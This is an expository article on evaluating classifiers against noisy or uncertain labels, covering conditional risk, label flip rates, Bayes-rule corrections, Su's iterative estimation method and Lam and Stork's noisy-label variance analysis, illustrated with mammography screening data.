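# Evaluating classifiers when the true labels are uncertain: conditional risk and expected loss under label noise

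## Loss, risk and the ways a label can be uncertain

A classifier is a rule that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of classes, based on a description of the case. People usually evaluate a classifier by running it on test cases whose classes are already recorded, and report the fraction of disagreements as an error rate. That works when the records are right, but if some are wrong, the error rate mixes the classifier's mistakes with the labeller's. Some cases may also have no right answer to record.

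Suppose a classifier reads screening mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and answers "cancer" or "no cancer". Its test labels come from a radiologist who read the same images and is sometimes wrong. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) measured how often radiologists make such errors. They studied 54,808 women screened in the Capital Region of Denmark, where two radiologists read each woman's images independently, and checked the readings against the national pathology register, with up to two years of follow-up. By that standard, 578 of the women had cancer. The first reader (a role that many radiologists filled, so the figures are averages) flagged 379 of them and missed 199, and also flagged 1,560 women who did not have cancer. Using a flag as a label for cancer is a simplification, because a flag in screening only means "call her back for more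 tests".

### Loss and risk

The feature vector x contains all the information the classifier receives about a case, here the pixels of the mammogram. The true class Y is 1 if the woman has cancer and 0 if she doesn't. The recorded label is Ỹ, the prediction is f(x), and the loss L(y, a) is the penalty for predicting a when the true class is y. An ordinary error rate uses 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. This suits screening poorly because a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall. Someone who considers it twenty times as harmful can set L(1, 0) = 20 and L(0, 1) = 1 without changing the definitions below.

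The pixels may leave it open whether a woman has cancer. The loss of a given answer at x is then uncertain too, and the sensible thing is to average it over the classes the case might have. The result is the conditional risk:

r(a | x) = Σ_y P(Y = y | x) · L(y, a)

With two classes, the single number η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x), the class probability, fixes the whole distribution. The risk of a classifier is its conditional risk averaged over all feature vectors:

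R(f) = E[L(Y, f(X))] = E[r(f(X) | X)]

The second equality is the law of total expectation. Averaging over classes at each x, and then over x, gives the same number as averaging over everything together. Under 0-1 loss this number is the error rate. If nine scans in ten have a conditional risk of 0.01 and the tenth has 0.30, the risk is 0.039, which describes the classifier as a whole fairly but is much too low for the tenth scan.

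At every x, the Bayes classifier gives the answer with the lowest conditional risk. Its risk under 0-1 loss is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with those features. The Bayes error is above zero whenever the features don't determine the class for some share of cases.

All of this concerns the true label Y, but the test set contains the noisy label Ỹ. Replacing Y with Ỹ gives the noisy risk, E[L(Ỹ, f(X))]. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses "risk" for comparisons with honest labels and "disagreement rate" for comparisons with a possibly faulty labeller. The distinction is useful because a published "error rate" is very often a disagreement rate.

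### Three situations behind one phrase

People say "the label is uncertain" about quite different things.

Sometimes the features don't determine the class, even though each case has a true one. A faint shadow on a mammogram might be a tumour or healthy tissue. A biopsy would show which, but its result isn't part of x, so η(x) is somewhere in the middle, say 0.3, even though nobody has made a mistake. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, point out that this kind of uncertainty always depends on what someone has measured. A die roll is random to an observer who knows only that somebody threw the die, but would be predictable to one who had measured every relevant physical quantity. Likewise, adding the biopsy result to x would push η(x) close to 0 or 1 and lower the Bayes error.

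Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, looked for such cases among magnified photographs of skin lesions. They showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 images that their neural networks consistently misclassified and 80 control images that all the networks classified correctly. They measured the dermatologists' agreement with the recorded diagnoses using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the difficult ones.

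The 0.08 could mean that the difficult images don't contain the answer, or that their records are wrong, since images on which every network contradicts the record are more likely to have wrong records. The first explanation has some support because the dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images (Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for several raters, fell from 0.456 to 0.275). If the images were clear and only the records were wrong, this agreement should not have fallen.

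A different problem arises when the fact exists but the label is wrong, as when a radiologist overlooks a woman's visible tumour and she is therefore labelled 0 in the test set. Finding these cases requires a better source than the label, but better sources also contain errors, so in practice "the true class" often means the best available record. In the Danish data, a cancer that nobody diagnosed during follow-up counts as "no cancer", and one that only started growing after the screening counts as a miss. Examining tissue under a microscope does not always settle the diagnosis either. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which agreement between observers of the tissue had a kappa of only about 0.5.

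For some tasks, no single class is right. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators matched photographs of people to a ten-step scale of skin tones. Even with reference images and a ten-page protocol, they chose the same step only 38.8% of the time, though they were within one step of each other 88% of the time. Carelessness or bad lighting may explain some of the disagreement, but a person whose skin falls between two steps has no true step for a better instrument to reveal, because the borders between steps are a convention. Gruber and colleagues allow for circumstances like this, where "truth" is not an adequate concept, and suggest measuring error against whatever the data collectors meant to capture.

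Published work divides label uncertainty in different ways. Frénay and Verleysen (2014), in *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, a survey that much later work builds on, list four sources of label noise: too little information for the labeller, plain labelling errors, subjective tasks, and slips in encoding or communication. These span all three situations. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) is much narrower. It assumes one correct label per image and sets annotator ambiguity aside as a separate problem. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, distinguish "annotation uncertainty", which comes from an imperfect labelling process, from "inherent uncertainty", which comes from limited information in x. More annotators, better training or better tools can reduce annotation uncertainty, but inherent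 uncertainty generally remains however many people look at the same picture. They also warn that it is hard to tell from disagreement alone which of the two is causing it.

This is hard partly because the situations affect each other. The radiologist in the example sees the same mammogram as the classifier. When the image doesn't determine the class, the radiologist also has to guess, and some of those guesses become wrong labels.

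### Flip rates, sensitivity, specificity and J

In a two-class problem, two flip rates describe how often a labeller records the wrong class. The rate ρ1 is the probability that the labeller records a true 1 as a 0, and ρ0 is the probability that they record a true 0 as a 1. Medical researchers use the complements of these rates. Sensitivity, 1 − ρ1, is the share of true 1s labelled correctly, and specificity, 1 − ρ0, is the share of true 0s labelled correctly. von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues put the first reader's sensitivity at 65.6% and specificity at 97.1%, so ρ1 = 0.344 and ρ0 = 0.029.

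The noise matrix T holds the same information in a form that extends to any number of classes. Each row is a true class, each column a recorded label, and each row sums to 1. For the first reader it looks like this:

| | Recorded 0 | Recorded 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True 0 | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| True 1 | 0.344 | 0.656 |

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 1 − ρ1 − ρ0. It is also the determinant of the two-by-two matrix. J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for an uninformative one. When it is 0, the matrix's two rows are identical, so the recorded label has the same distribution whatever the truth is. The first reader's J is 0.627. The second reader has a sensitivity of 61.6% and a specificity of 97.6%, so J is 0.592.

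J is worth using even though the plain error rate is simpler, because the error rate can be badly misleading when one class is rare. The first reader was wrong about 199 + 1,560 = 1,759 women, or 3.2%. A labeller who wrote "no cancer" for everyone without looking would have been wrong about only 578, or 1.1%, but would have a J of 0. Frénay and Verleysen make the general point that a low overall error rate is compatible with getting a rare class wrong almost every time.

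T gives the probability of a record given the truth, which is easy to confuse with the probability people often want, that of the truth given a record. Only 379 of the 1,939 women the first reader flagged had cancer, about one in five, even though the reader's specificity was 97.1%. This is because women without cancer outnumbered women with it by more than ninety to one.

Flip rates also depend on the labeller and the setting. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, and their sensitivities ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificities from 34% to 85%. Those specificities are much lower than the Danish ones. Much of the gap may arise because the researchers counted an intermediate rating (category III of the standard five-point scale) as positive, and more than half of the false positives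 had that rating.

### Uniform, class-conditional and instance-dependent noise

How much T can say about an individual case depends on what the errors depend on.

Uniform noise has the same rate for every true class and every x. With two classes, this means ρ1 = ρ0, and J is 1 minus twice the common rate. With more classes, people usually assume that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. Accidental clicks and typing slips can plausibly cause uniform noise. Frénay and Verleysen cite estimates that about 5% of entries in real-world databases contain encoding errors when nobody takes specific measures against them.

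With class-conditional noise, the error rate depends only on the true class, so one matrix T applies to every case. Frénay and Verleysen give the example of a medical study that compares patients with healthy controls. The patients get a biopsy, but doctors won't perform one on healthy volunteers, so the controls get a weaker test and their labels are less reliable. For two classes, Diochnos gives the usual requirement that the two flip rates sum to less than 1, or equivalently that J > 0. One rate can exceed one half if the other is small enough.

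Instance-dependent noise also varies with x, so the flip rates are functions ρ1(x) and ρ0(x). In mammography, for example, dense breast tissue can hide a tumour, and density is visible in the image. The first Danish reader's sensitivity was 72.6% for women with the least dense tissue and 44.4% for those with the densest. The second figure is rough because there were only 36 cancers in the densest group, but a much larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Mistry, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance*, followed 564,681 women in New South Wales and counted the cancers diagnosed outside the programme within two years of a screening that did not find them. These made up 57 of 482 cancers among women with the least dense tissue and 68 of 144 among those with the densest. The 65.6% in the matrix above is therefore an average over women,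 and the sensitivity for an individual woman may be quite different.

Researchers often assume class-conditional noise anyway, because they rarely have the data for anything finer. No public study records how several readers labelled each image in a large collection of skin photographs, so *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates nine dermatologists per image from a single eight-by-eight matrix and describes this as a deliberate simplification.

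### Noise in training labels and noise in test labels

A lot of research on label noise is about training. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), for instance, defines label noise as errors in the labels of training samples. The concern is that deep networks may fit these errors.

Noisy training labels don't have to ruin a model, though. Diochnos presents a classic result that Dana Angluin and Philip Laird published in 1988. Suppose the true class is a fixed function of x, that function belongs to a finite set H of candidate rules, and noise flips each training label independently at a uniform rate of at most ρ, with ρ below one half. Choose the rule in H that disagrees least with the noisy labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on correctly labelled cases is below ε, provided the number of training examples m satisfies

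m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2ρ)²)

The noise affects the required number of examples only through the factor (1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the flip rate. A flip rate of 20% multiplies that number by about 2.8, and one of 40% multiplies it by 25. More data of the same kind is enough to compensate for the noise, and the resulting model can be much more accurate than its labels.

Adding more data of the same kind does not correct for label noise in a test set, because the measured error converges to the noisy risk rather than the true risk. A perfect classifier would show an error rate of 3.2% against the first Danish reader's labels, while a classifier that reproduced all of that reader's mistakes would show zero. Label noise also affects measurements of calibration, which is how well a classifier's stated probabilities match observed frequencies (of the cases it gives 0.8, about 80% should be positive).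 *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that these measurements usually treat held-out labels as the truth, and that noisy labels mix the classifier's faults with the annotators' habits.

Angluin and Laird proved that a model trained on noisy labels can be good if the noise is uniform and H contains the right rule. Real noise is seldom uniform, and nobody knows in advance that H contains the right rule, so checking whether a particular model is good requires some information about the true label Y. The most direct source is a calibration set, a small sample of cases that have both the noisy label and a trusted one (the name has nothing to do with calibrated probabilities). For the mammograms, that could mean looking up a few thousand of the women in the pathology register, since a few hundred would include too few cancers to estimate ρ1.

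## Computing expected loss at a single feature vector

Computing the conditional risk, r(a | x) = Σ_y P(Y = y | x) · L(y, a), requires a loss for every combination of class and answer, and a probability for every class. The evaluator chooses the losses but has to estimate the probabilities from evidence, which is the harder part.

### Three common losses

Under 0-1 loss, the risk of an answer is the total probability of all the other classes, so r(a | x) = 1 − P(Y = a | x), and the more probable class always has the lower risk. For the mammogram with the faint shadow, where η(x) = 0.3, answering "cancer" has a risk of 0.7 and answering "no cancer" has a risk of 0.3.

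That changes when errors have different costs. Write c₁ for L(1, 0), the cost of a miss, and c₀ for L(0, 1), the cost of a false alarm. Then

r(0 | x) = η(x) · c₁  and  r(1 | x) = (1 − η(x)) · c₀

Suppose η(x) = 0.3, a miss has a loss of c₁ = 20, and a false alarm has a loss of c₀ = 1. Then "no cancer" has a risk of 0.3 × 20 = 6, and "cancer" has a risk of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. "Cancer" has the lower risk whenever η(x) exceeds c₀/(c₀ + c₁), which here is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

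Log loss is for classifiers that answer with a probability q of class 1 instead of naming a class. It charges −ln q if the true class is 1 and −ln(1 − q) if it is 0, so

r(q | x) = −η(x) ln q − (1 − η(x)) ln(1 − q)

The expected log loss is lowest at q = η(x), so a classifier can't reduce it by overstating or understating the probability. When η(x) = 0.3, the expected loss is 0.61 for q = 0.3, 0.69 for q = 0.5 and 1.64 for q = 0.9. The minimum is above zero because x doesn't determine the class.

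### A proposal for labels that are right with probability α

In *Xtreme Margin*, Wali (2022) suggests using conditional risk to evaluate classifiers when the labels are uncertain. Most of the paper is about a new loss function for two-class problems, with an adjustable weight for each class, but in a short section near the end Wali considers medical images labelled by radiologists. Wali argues that if those labels are right only with probability α, the evaluation should account for this, and that the conditional risk may be more robust than an ordinary cost function.

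The paper doesn't test this. Its experiments compare the new loss with two standard ones on two public datasets, and they treat the recorded labels as correct throughout. α also never enters the formula. Wali defines the conditional risk with P(Y = y | x), as above, but gives no way to get from α to that probability. When Wali substitutes the new loss into the sum, the symbol y stands both for the class and for the classifier's score, and the true label, which the sum should have averaged out, is still in the expression. (The section's heading also abbreviates conditional risk as "CVaR", which normally means conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of outcomes.)

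The notation error is easy to fix, and the sum then works for Wali's loss as for any other. With both weights set to 1, a score of 0.8 gives a loss of about 0.74 if the true class is 1 and 2.17 if it is 0. At η(x) = 0.1, the conditional risk is 0.1 × 0.74 + 0.9 × 2.17 ≈ 2.03. Converting α to class probabilities is harder, because "right with probability α" can mean two different things.

### What α might mean

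Label accuracy might mean P(Y = Ỹ | x, Ỹ), the probability that this label on this particular case is right. A radiologist who says "I'm 90% sure about this one" is estimating that probability. It might instead mean P(Ỹ = Y | Y), the probability that the labeller gets a case right given its true class. If a study finds that radiologists catch 90% of tumours, the 90% is this second probability for cases with tumours, also called sensitivity.

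P(Y = Ỹ | x, Ỹ) can go straight into the sum as a weight, because it is a probability about the true class. The labeller's sensitivity and specificity are probabilities about the label, so they first have to go through Bayes' rule, together with η(x):

P(Y = 1 | x, Ỹ = 1) = η(x)(1 − ρ1) / [η(x)(1 − ρ1) + (1 − η(x))ρ0]

With instance-dependent noise, the flip rates must be those at this x.

Take a patient with η(x) = 0.1 and a labeller whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. The label is positive, and the classifier also says positive. Under 0-1 loss, there are at least four numbers that someone might report as the classifier's loss on this patient:

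| What supplies the class probability | Probability of disease | Loss of answering "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The label, taken as the truth | 1 | 0 |
| α = 0.9, used directly as the weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| x and the label, through Bayes' rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x alone | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The 0.5 is easier to see with counts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with this x, 100 have the disease, and the labeller marks 90 of them positive. The other 900 don't have it, but the labeller marks 90 of them positive too. Half of the 180 positive labels are therefore wrong, even though the labeller is right about 90% of the patients with the disease and 90% of those without it.

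The loss of 0 means only that the classifier and the labeller agree. The 0.1 is the labeller's error rate. It equals the chance that this positive label is wrong only if η(x) is 0.5, meaning that the features favour neither class. The 0.5 is the chance that the classifier is wrong about this patient, given both the features and the label, so it is the number to use for judging the classifier on this test case. The 0.9 is the conditional risk r(1 | x), the share of all 1,000 patients for whom "positive" would be wrong. It is also the risk of predicting "positive" for a new patient with the same features but no label.

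The losses 0.5 and 0.9 are both right because they are chances given different information. The first uses the patient's label, and the second averages over the labels the patient might have received. The label is positive for 180 of the 1,000 patients, and the loss of answering "positive" is then 0.5. It is negative for the other 820, of whom 810 don't have the disease, so the loss is then 810/820, or about 0.988. The average is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 ≈ 0.9. Using α as the weight fails this check because it gives a loss of 0.1 when the label is positive and 0.9 when it is negative, which average to 0.756.

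Now let a missed disease cost ten times as much as a false alarm. The losses of answering "positive" stay the same, because that answer can only ever be a false alarm. The losses of answering "negative" change a lot:

| What supplies the class probability | Loss of "positive" | Loss of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| The label, taken as the truth | 0 | 10 |
| α = 0.9, used directly as the weight | 0.1 | 9 |
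| x and the label, through Bayes' rule | 0.5 | 5 |
| x alone | 0.9 | 1 |

Given x alone, "positive" is now slightly the better answer because η(x) is just above the threshold of 1/11 (about 0.091), even though that answer will be wrong for nine patients in ten. When the label is positive, the mistaken use of α exaggerates the advantage of "positive", giving a ratio of 90 to 1 between the two losses where Bayes' rule gives 10 to 1. Averaging over labels still recovers the expected loss given x alone. The loss of "negative" is 5 when the label is positive and about 0.12 when it is negative, and 0.18 × 5 + 0.82 × 0.12 ≈ 1.

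### From one case to a test set

Let p_i be the probability that the classifier's answer to case i is right, given whatever information is available about that case. The expected accuracy on n cases is the mean of the p_i. If the cases are independent, the variance of the accuracy is

(1/n²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)

If each of 100 independent answers has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the expected accuracy is 0.90 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.09)/100 = 0.03, so the accuracy probably lies between about 0.84 and 0.96. That standard deviation is the largest possible for 100 independent answers with a mean probability of 0.9. It would be zero if 90 of the answers were certainly right and 10 certainly wrong.

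The interval is too narrow in two common situations. The first is a claim about future cases, because the interval describes only these 100 cases and ignores sampling variation. The second is when the p_i are estimates, because the interval treats them as exact. If they all depend on one estimate of a labeller's specificity and that estimate is too high, they are all wrong in the same direction, and adding more cases won't average the error away.

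The experts who made the labels can supply such probabilities. Gray, Ferson and Kreinovich (2021), in *How to Gauge the Quality of a Testing Method*, consider doctors who aren't certain of their own diagnoses. They write that evaluators usually either drop the uncertain cases or treat every diagnosis as the truth. They suggest turning the doctor's confidence into a probability of disease instead, so a positive diagnosis with 80% confidence becomes 0.8 and a negative one with the same confidence becomes 0.2.

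A doctor who can't state their confidence in a diagnosis as a number can instead choose between two bets, one that pays $100 with probability p and one that pays $100 if the diagnosis is right. Preferring to bet on the diagnosis implies a confidence above p. Setting p to the midpoint of the remaining range each time gives the doctor's confidence to within 1/16 after three questions and 1/128 after six.

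Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the disease. Its expected value is then the mean probability of disease among the flagged patients. If the classifier flagged four patients with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the expected precision is 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

A doctor's stated confidence is a probability about this particular case, so it can serve as a weight without Bayes' rule. The doctors must be well calibrated, which the formulas assume. Gray and colleagues report no experiments.

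Their fallback for when nobody has recorded a confidence for each case is more worrying. They suggest using the share of past cases in which the expert was right, for positive and negative diagnoses alike. If that share is 1 − ε, the expected precision is (1 − 2ε) times the precision measured against the expert's labels, plus ε. The first Danish reader was right about 96.8% of the women, so ε = 0.032. If a classifier flags exactly the same women as that reader, its precision against the reader's labels is 1, and the formula gives an expected precision of 96.8%. But only 19.5% of the flagged women had cancer. The formula is wrong here because it applies the reader's overall accuracy to both groups, when the reader was right about 19.5% of the flagged women and 99.6% of the others.

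### Why the F-score doesn't average

Accuracy and precision are easy because their denominators are known: the number of cases, and the number of cases the classifier flagged. The denominator of sensitivity is the number of true 1s, which is uncertain for the same reason as the numerator. The F-score (here F1, which combines precision and sensitivity) has the same problem. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, it is

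F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 of a set is not an average of per-case F1 scores, and putting the expected counts into the formula doesn't give the expected F1. Suppose there are two cases, each with a 0.5 chance of being a true 1, and the classifier flags only one of them. The expected counts are TP = FP = FN = 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.5. But the four equally likely sets of true labels give F1 values of 1, 2/3, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.42.

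*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) adds up the expected counts and computes F1 from them. The gap between this value and the expected F1 usually shrinks as the test set grows, because the counts vary less relative to their size, so the shortcut is reasonable for large test sets.

Sampling avoids the approximation. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) evaluate classifiers on test sets that lack some labels. They draw a complete set of labels at random using the probability for each case, compute the score, and repeat, which gives a distribution of scores with a mean and a spread. They also prove that the distribution of ratios like F1 is approximately normal for large test sets. Assuming instead that the classifier was right about every missing label, and then that it was wrong about every one, gave ranges too wide to be useful when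 10% to 30% of the labels were missing.

### Su's method

*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) gives the full calculation for a test set with noisy labels from one or more labellers. Su compares the task to marking a multiple-choice quiz using answer keys written by teaching assistants with bad handwriting. The student's answers are also evidence about which answers are right, so the marker should use them too.

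The method assumes that the evaluator knows the flip rates of each labeller, which usually have to be estimated separately, and π, the share of true 1s. It assumes that the cases are independent. Finally, it assumes that once the true class is fixed, the classifier's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. The features x play no direct part. Each case starts from the overall share π instead of η(x), and Bayes' rule then adds the evidence from the label and the prediction:

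P(Y = 1 | f(x), Ỹ) ∝ π · P(f(x) | Y = 1) · P(Ỹ | Y = 1)

We then compute the same product for Y = 0 and compare the two. Suppose π = 0.1, the labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. A positive label alone gives a 0.5 chance of disease. If the classifier's output is also positive, the chance rises to 0.73, and if it is negative, the chance falls to 0.22.

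The classifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are what the evaluator is trying to find out, so Su estimates them iteratively. Both rates start at 0.5, which amounts to ignoring the predictions. The algorithm computes the probability of disease for every case, uses those probabilities to estimate the two rates, and repeats with the new rates until they change by less than 0.001. The final probabilities give a distribution for each score, including sensitivity and F1.

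Su calls this minimum mean-square error testing, because the mean of that distribution is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. The algorithm never decides what the true labels are, because wrong decisions would carry over into the scores.

In the main experiment, Su simulated 1,000 cases, of which about 20% were true 1s, and five labellers who each labelled only some of them. There were about 2.8 labels per case. The simulation also supplied the true labels, so Su could check the estimates:

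| | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.712 | 0.810 |
| Su's method | 0.700 | 0.795 |
| Guess the true labels, then score against them | 0.720 | 0.868 |
| Score against each labeller, then average | 0.636 | 0.615 |

Guessing the true labels did slightly better on accuracy here but much worse on sensitivity. Su then repeated the comparison for 100 classifiers with different combinations of sensitivity and false-alarm rate. The errors of Su's method averaged about 0.012, with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The alternatives' errors had standard deviations ranging from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, so they could easily be wrong by 10 or 20 percentage points.

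When Su left the predictions out of the per-case probabilities, the estimates became inaccurate and the 95% intervals missed the true values. This problem doesn't arise with η(x), because x determines the prediction, so conditioning on x already accounts for it.

These are good results, but the labels in every experiment were simulated, and Su gave the method the exact error rates used to generate them. The simulation also made the labellers' errors independent of the classifier's. Su admits that this assumption may be strong, but defends it by arguing that a classifier typically predicts without access to the labels. A classifier can still make the same mistake as the labeller without seeing the label, for instance when dense tissue hides a tumour from both.

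As an extreme case, suppose 10% of patients have the disease, a single labeller has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and the classifier always gives the same answer as the labeller. Its true accuracy is 90%, which the first round of Su's algorithm estimates correctly. The second round then counts each prediction as independent confirmation of the label it duplicates, and the estimated accuracy rises to 98%. It passes 99% after the third round and continues towards 100%. By the third round, the estimated share of patients with the disease has also risen from 10% to nearly 18%, which is a warning sign. Real classifiers won't copy a labeller this closely, but one trained on the same radiologists' labels could pick up some of their habits, and its estimated accuracy would then be too high.

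### When the classifier grades itself

An evaluator who has neither expert confidence nor flip rates could use the class probabilities from the classifier under test. *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions* (2022) describes the reasoning for one case: if the model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, its expected accuracy on that case is 0.6. By this reasoning, the mean of these probabilities over a test set estimates accuracy without any labels.

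An obvious objection to this estimate is that it relies on the classifier's own probabilities. If a classifier gives every answer a probability of 0.99, its estimated accuracy is 99%, however many answers are wrong. If two classifiers give identical answers, the one with the more extreme probabilities gets the higher estimate. In a two-class problem, a classifier that always picks the class with the higher stated probability can never get an estimate below 50%, even if all its answers are wrong. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that the raw probabilities of modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, which makes the accuracy estimates too optimistic.

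Calibration is the usual remedy. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a perfectly calibrated model as one that is right with probability c whenever its confidence is c. Such a model's mean confidence equals its accuracy, so calibration corrects the estimate of overall accuracy for cases from the same population.

Calibration doesn't make the probability right at each x. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that always outputs a confidence of 0.5 when the two classes are equally common. It is perfectly calibrated because half of its answers are right. But the features might determine the class completely, so that η(x) is always 0 or 1. The conditional risk of each answer is then also 0 or 1, and the classifier's estimate of 0.5 is wrong at every x, even though it is correct on average.

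An estimate of overall accuracy can also be correct while the estimates for particular classes are wrong. Li and colleagues explain that networks trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident when predicting the common class and underconfident when predicting the rare one. The usual methods apply one correction to all the probabilities, which can correct the overall estimate but widen the gap between the classes, making estimates of sensitivity wrong. Li and colleagues instead fit a separate correction for each class and combine several measures of confidence. Over six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report that this reduced estimation error on real-world classification tasks by 43% compared with the best earlier methods.

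Calibration can also fail when the classifier is used on a new population. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, notes that it typically gets worse under covariate shift, a change in which kinds of x turn up, as might happen when a hospital gets a new scanner. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, developed a method that adapts the calibration to the new cases. In tests on synthetic data with this kind of shift, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that plain average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, but that the ranking depended heavily on the case.

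All of these corrections need labels to calibrate against, and those labels may be noisy too. In the earlier example with η(x) = 0.1, the labeller marks 18% of such patients positive, so a classifier that matches the labels perfectly at this x outputs 0.18. Someone who mistakes 0.18 for η(x) and applies Bayes' rule to a positive label gets a 0.66 chance of disease instead of the correct 0.5. The labeller's false alarms are counted twice, once through the calibration and once through the label. Avoiding this requires either trusted labels for the calibration or a way to recover η(x) from noisy labels, and such recovery isn't always possible.

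## What changes when a classifier is scored against one noisy label

Su's method needs flip rates and a probability for every case, but evaluators usually report only how often the classifier disagrees with one recorded label. The gap between that rate and the true error rate depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the classifier and the labeller make mistakes on the same cases.

### Measured error and true error

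With two classes, the classifier disagrees with the label exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. When both are wrong, they have both picked the only wrong class, so they agree and the case counts as a success. Write e for the true error rate P(f(X) ≠ Y), ρ for the share of wrong labels P(Ỹ ≠ Y), and m for the measured error rate P(f(X) ≠ Ỹ). The classifier alone is wrong with probability e − P(both wrong), and the label alone is wrong with probability ρ − P(both wrong). Adding these gives

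m = e + ρ − 2 · P(both wrong)

This holds for any kind of label noise. (With more than two classes, the classifier and the label can be wrong in different ways and still disagree, so the last term becomes P(both wrong) + P(both wrong with the same answer).)

If the noise is uniform and independent of the classifier's errors, then P(both wrong) = ρe, and

m = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

If a classifier has a true error rate of 0.05 and the labels are wrong 10% of the time, the measured error is 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Out of 1,000 cases, the classifier is wrong on 50, the label is wrong on 100, and both are wrong on 5. The classifier and the label therefore disagree on 45 + 95 = 140 cases, and the classifier is right in 95 of them. A perfect classifier would have a measured error of 0.10 on the same labels.

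Label noise can lower measures of performance on a rare class much more than it lowers accuracy. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the labeller and the classifier each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, with independent errors. The classifier's measured accuracy is 0.82 instead of 0.90. Its measured sensitivity is 0.50 instead of 0.90, because half of the patients with positive labels are healthy and the classifier correctly classifies most of them as healthy.

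Remote-sensing researchers have the same problem when they check maps against imperfect reference data. They usually assume the reference data are perfect, as *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) notes. *Assessing the accuracy of land cover change with imperfect ground reference data* simulated several kinds of error in such data. In these simulations, a 10% error in the reference data caused "producer's accuracy" (that field's name for sensitivity) to be underestimated by 18.5% if the errors were independent and overestimated by 12.3% if they were correlated. So even the direction of the bias depends on P(both wrong).

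### How many noisy labels equal one clean label

Su notes that the literature on testing with noisy labels is still small compared with the literature on training with them. In an early paper on testing, *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, Lam and Stork (2003) derive how many noisy test labels are worth one perfect label for estimating a classifier's error rate. They assume that the evaluator knows the mislabelling rate and that the labeller and the classifier are statistically independent.

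The calculation compares two variances. With n clean labels, the observed error rate has variance e(1 − e)/n. With n noisy labels, the evaluator observes an estimate of m and has to solve the identity for e, which means subtracting ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ. The division also magnifies the sampling error, so the variance of the estimate is m(1 − m)/(n(1 − 2ρ)²). The number of noisy labels that equal one clean label is the ratio of the two:

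m(1 − m) / [(1 − 2ρ)² · e(1 − e)]

In the example this is (0.14 × 0.86)/(0.64 × 0.0475) = 3.96, so about four noisy labels do the work of one clean one. Other rates give quite different answers:

| | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| e = 0.05 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
| e = 0.01 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 45.9 |

Lam and Stork remark that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. That is true for a mediocre classifier, but it rises steeply as the classifier improves, because the real errors become rarer and harder to detect among label errors, whose rate stays the same.

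The variance also doesn't account for error in ρ. If the labels are wrong 10% of the time but the evaluator assumes 9%, the estimate of e converges to (0.14 − 0.09)/0.82 = 0.061 instead of 0.05, and collecting more noisy labels won't correct this error.

Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds for the case where independence fails. The identity shows where such bounds come from. P(both wrong) can't be negative, and it can't exceed e or ρ. For a given measured error this implies

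|m − ρ| ≤ e ≤ m + ρ

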